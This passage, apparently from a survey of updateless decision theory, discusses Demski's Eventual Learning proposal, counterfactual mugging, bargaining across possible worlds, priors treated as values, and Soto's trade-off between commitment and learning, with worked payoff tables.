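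To let the agent learn, Demski defines a condition called Eventual Learning. Pₜ is what the agent's beliefs would be if it had updated its original prior, P₀, on everything it had observed by time t. Under this condition, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but eventually passes every fixed time. If f(t) always equals t, the agent updates on each observation immediately. If f(t) stays at 0, it is an ordinary UDT agent and violates the condition.

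Suppose the lag is 52 weeks. In the endless mugging, the agent pays $5,200 over a year and then stops, because its prior now includes the result of the toss. It also stops deferring to the lizards after a year on Earth. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, however, the agent pays every time, because the latest result is always too recent to be in its prior. So this agent learns which world it is in and still pays in counterfactual muggings.

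The drawback is that the agent stops following its plans once the lag has passed. Judged by the original prior, it gives up $4,950 for every week in which it refuses Omega, so before the toss it would have wanted to remove the lag. A predictor could also exploit the lag. If the agent had to look at a full transparent box for fourteen months before choosing, it would take both boxes, so a predictor who foresaw this would leave that box empty.

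Demski imagines a critic who raises an objection of this kind. The critic says that UDT departs from what is best in the agent's own world only when it has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes the agent ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior is good. When we write a thought experiment, we assume that the prior is good.

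The critic also says that an agent that updates has a motive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves too. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved this for UDT agents that choose a whole policy in a fair world, which weakens the reply. But Lizard World is fair in their sense, because the lizards respond only to behaviour, so an agent that obeys imaginary lizards also has no motive to modify itself.

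One could instead keep UDT and restrict the prior so that no world can go on rewarding the agent indefinitely for what it does in another. The critic replies that unless reality has the same restriction, this amounts to advising people to be deluded. Demski doesn't claim that reality has this restriction or endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. As edited in May 2026, LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* still describes the aim as combining the advantages of updating and not updating, by allowing some changes in probabilities without full updating.

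Demski also sketches a way to limit how much the agent gives up in one possible world for gains in another. The agent treats the two results of the toss as parties to a negotiation. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases rather than the average, as a standard model of bargaining recommends if both parties get nothing without a deal.

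| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it won the toss | Wealth if it lost | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The bargaining agent pays twice, while an agent that maximises the average pays all five times. An agent with a fixed prior and a constant value for money would choose to stop after two payments only if it was exactly indifferent to paying. To be indifferent, it would have to give the winning side of the coin a weight of 1/101, even though everyone calls the coin fair.

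The result also depends on what happens if the negotiation fails. If each side could then keep its $500, the losing side would never agree to pay, because it gets nothing in return. Demski recognises this and suggests imagining the mugging as part of a larger bargain, but leaves the details open.

### The prior as a measure of caring

These proposals all treat the prior as a set of beliefs, which could be better or worse. Some people on LessWrong prefer to treat it as part of the agent's values. One participant in a discussion of UDT saw no difference between giving a world a higher prior probability and trying harder to make that world go well.

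The way a UDT agent compares policies supports this reading. It multiplies each world's prior probability by the value of the results there, so doubling a world's probability and halving the value of everything that happens in it leaves every product, and therefore every choice, the same. Probabilities and values have different roles in an agent that updates, because evidence changes only the probabilities, but in a UDT agent both stay fixed.

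On this reading, an agent that has lost the toss should refuse to pay Omega only if it cares more than 100 times as much about the world where it lost as about the world where it won. Likewise, it should two-box only if it cares more than 999 times as much about worlds with the anti-Newcomb game as about worlds with Newcomb's problem. This changes dankane's difficulty, because there is no true ratio to discover, and an agent that reports its weights honestly can't be mistaken about them.

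But somebody still has to choose the weights. Dai raises this problem for self-locating belief in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a list of unsolved problems. UDT treats the disagreement between halfers and thirders, for example, as a difference in preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. In the comments, Dai added that calling something a preference doesn't solve the problem until we know either which preferences are correct or that none are. Doing so turns a question about probability into an ethical question, which is a kind people have a poor record of answering.

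Dai had said that a subjective or arbitrary prior would be an unsatisfying answer. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy was less troubled, and argued in the same comments that the prior is subjective but that reasonable priors belong to a common class in which no two differ by more than some constant factor. An agent tends to do well in the kinds of worlds its prior favours, so no prior is best everywhere.

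Kosoy's proposal may be enough for an agent with plenty of time to learn, but it doesn't settle which policy to choose in the 2014 games. Suppose one prior makes the two games equally likely, and a second differs from it by a factor of only 40 on each game, making Newcomb's problem less likely and the anti-Newcomb game more likely. The second prior then makes the anti-Newcomb game 1,600 times as likely as Newcomb's problem, so the two priors lead to opposite policies.

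Demski thinks that some priors are better than others, and that accuracy alone can't explain why. Every coin lands heads or tails, so the most accurate prior would give the actual result a probability of 1. An agent with that prior would never pay Omega after losing. We need another standard to say that the agent *should* start with even odds. Demski suggests calling a toss fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses in which the proportion of heads settles near half, with no other pattern the agent could exploit.

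Treating the prior as a matter of values causes further trouble if the agent is still learning what it values. Demski's imaginary critic wants to give a UDT agent our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is, so the critic then wants the agent to find out and update on the answer. The commenter cousin_it replied that ordinary UDT can do this, since its policy can be to investigate and then act on what it finds.

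Demski answered with the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it values rainbows or puppies. It gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and it will see evidence that shows which is true. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if the agent values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. The table compares the agent's policies when each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, and when it also counts what happens in the other world, at the same value.

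| Policy | Only its own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

If only its own world counts, the agent follows the evidence, as cousin_it expected. If both worlds count, it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter, because rainbows are easier to produce and the rainbow hypothesis still has half the weight. Demski calls hypotheses under which both worlds count "nosy neighbors". They have the same structure as Lizard World, with values in place of rewards.

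One could try to let the agent update only about its values. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter worried about how such an agent would treat a variant of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box and $10 in another box only if it expects the agent to take just one of them. On seeing the $1,000, the agent might infer that the other box has money in it too, conclude that the world it cares about is one where both boxes are full, and so take both. If probabilities and values are interchangeable, the agent's choices don't distinguish its values from its beliefs about the boxes, so it has no obvious way to update one without the other.

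### Commitment against information

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, argued in 2024 that every choice of prior and rate of learning involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent may face a counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of π. If it lets its choices depend on the digit, it can use that knowledge in other situations, but it will refuse to pay when it loses. Ignoring the digit preserves the benefit of paying but gives up those other uses. The same choice arises for every piece of information, and there are endlessly many compromises between updating on everything and updating on nothing.

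Yudkowsky objected that a UDT agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide which of its later acts should depend on which facts, while knowing little about those facts. The agent also can't learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because it has already updated if that choice depends on what it has learned, and is otherwise relying on its prior.

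Soto's main concern is the game of chicken, in which each of two players can insist or give way, and the worst result for both is a crash, which happens if both insist. A player who waits and gives way if the other insists avoids a crash but gives the other a reason to insist. A player who commits to insisting may make the other give way. If winning is worth 1, giving way 0 and crashing −10, a player who must either commit now or give way should commit if it thinks the probability that the other will give way is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both players start with a credence of 95% that the other will give way, both commit and both get −10. Each did what was best by its own prior but could have avoided the crash by learning about the other first.

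One commenter suggested that a natural dividing line is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent that did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in muggings based on digits of π, but the commenter doubted that these would be common. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might gain by committing before doing the calculations.

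In Soto's view, Macé and colleagues also leave the trade-off in place, but they look for partial commitments that seem safe given what we know now. A commenter defended their proposal by distinguishing two cases. If the agent knows of a specific way that revising its prior could hurt it, the theory can itself recommend not revising. If the agent knows of none, expecting revision to do harm would be arbitrary.

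Demski hopes to get part of both benefits by accepting offers like Omega's some of the time, or only finitely often. Over a long series of muggings, an agent could pay in some and refuse in others, which would limit its losses in any one world. But if Omega comes only once, the agent has to either hand over the $100 or keep it.
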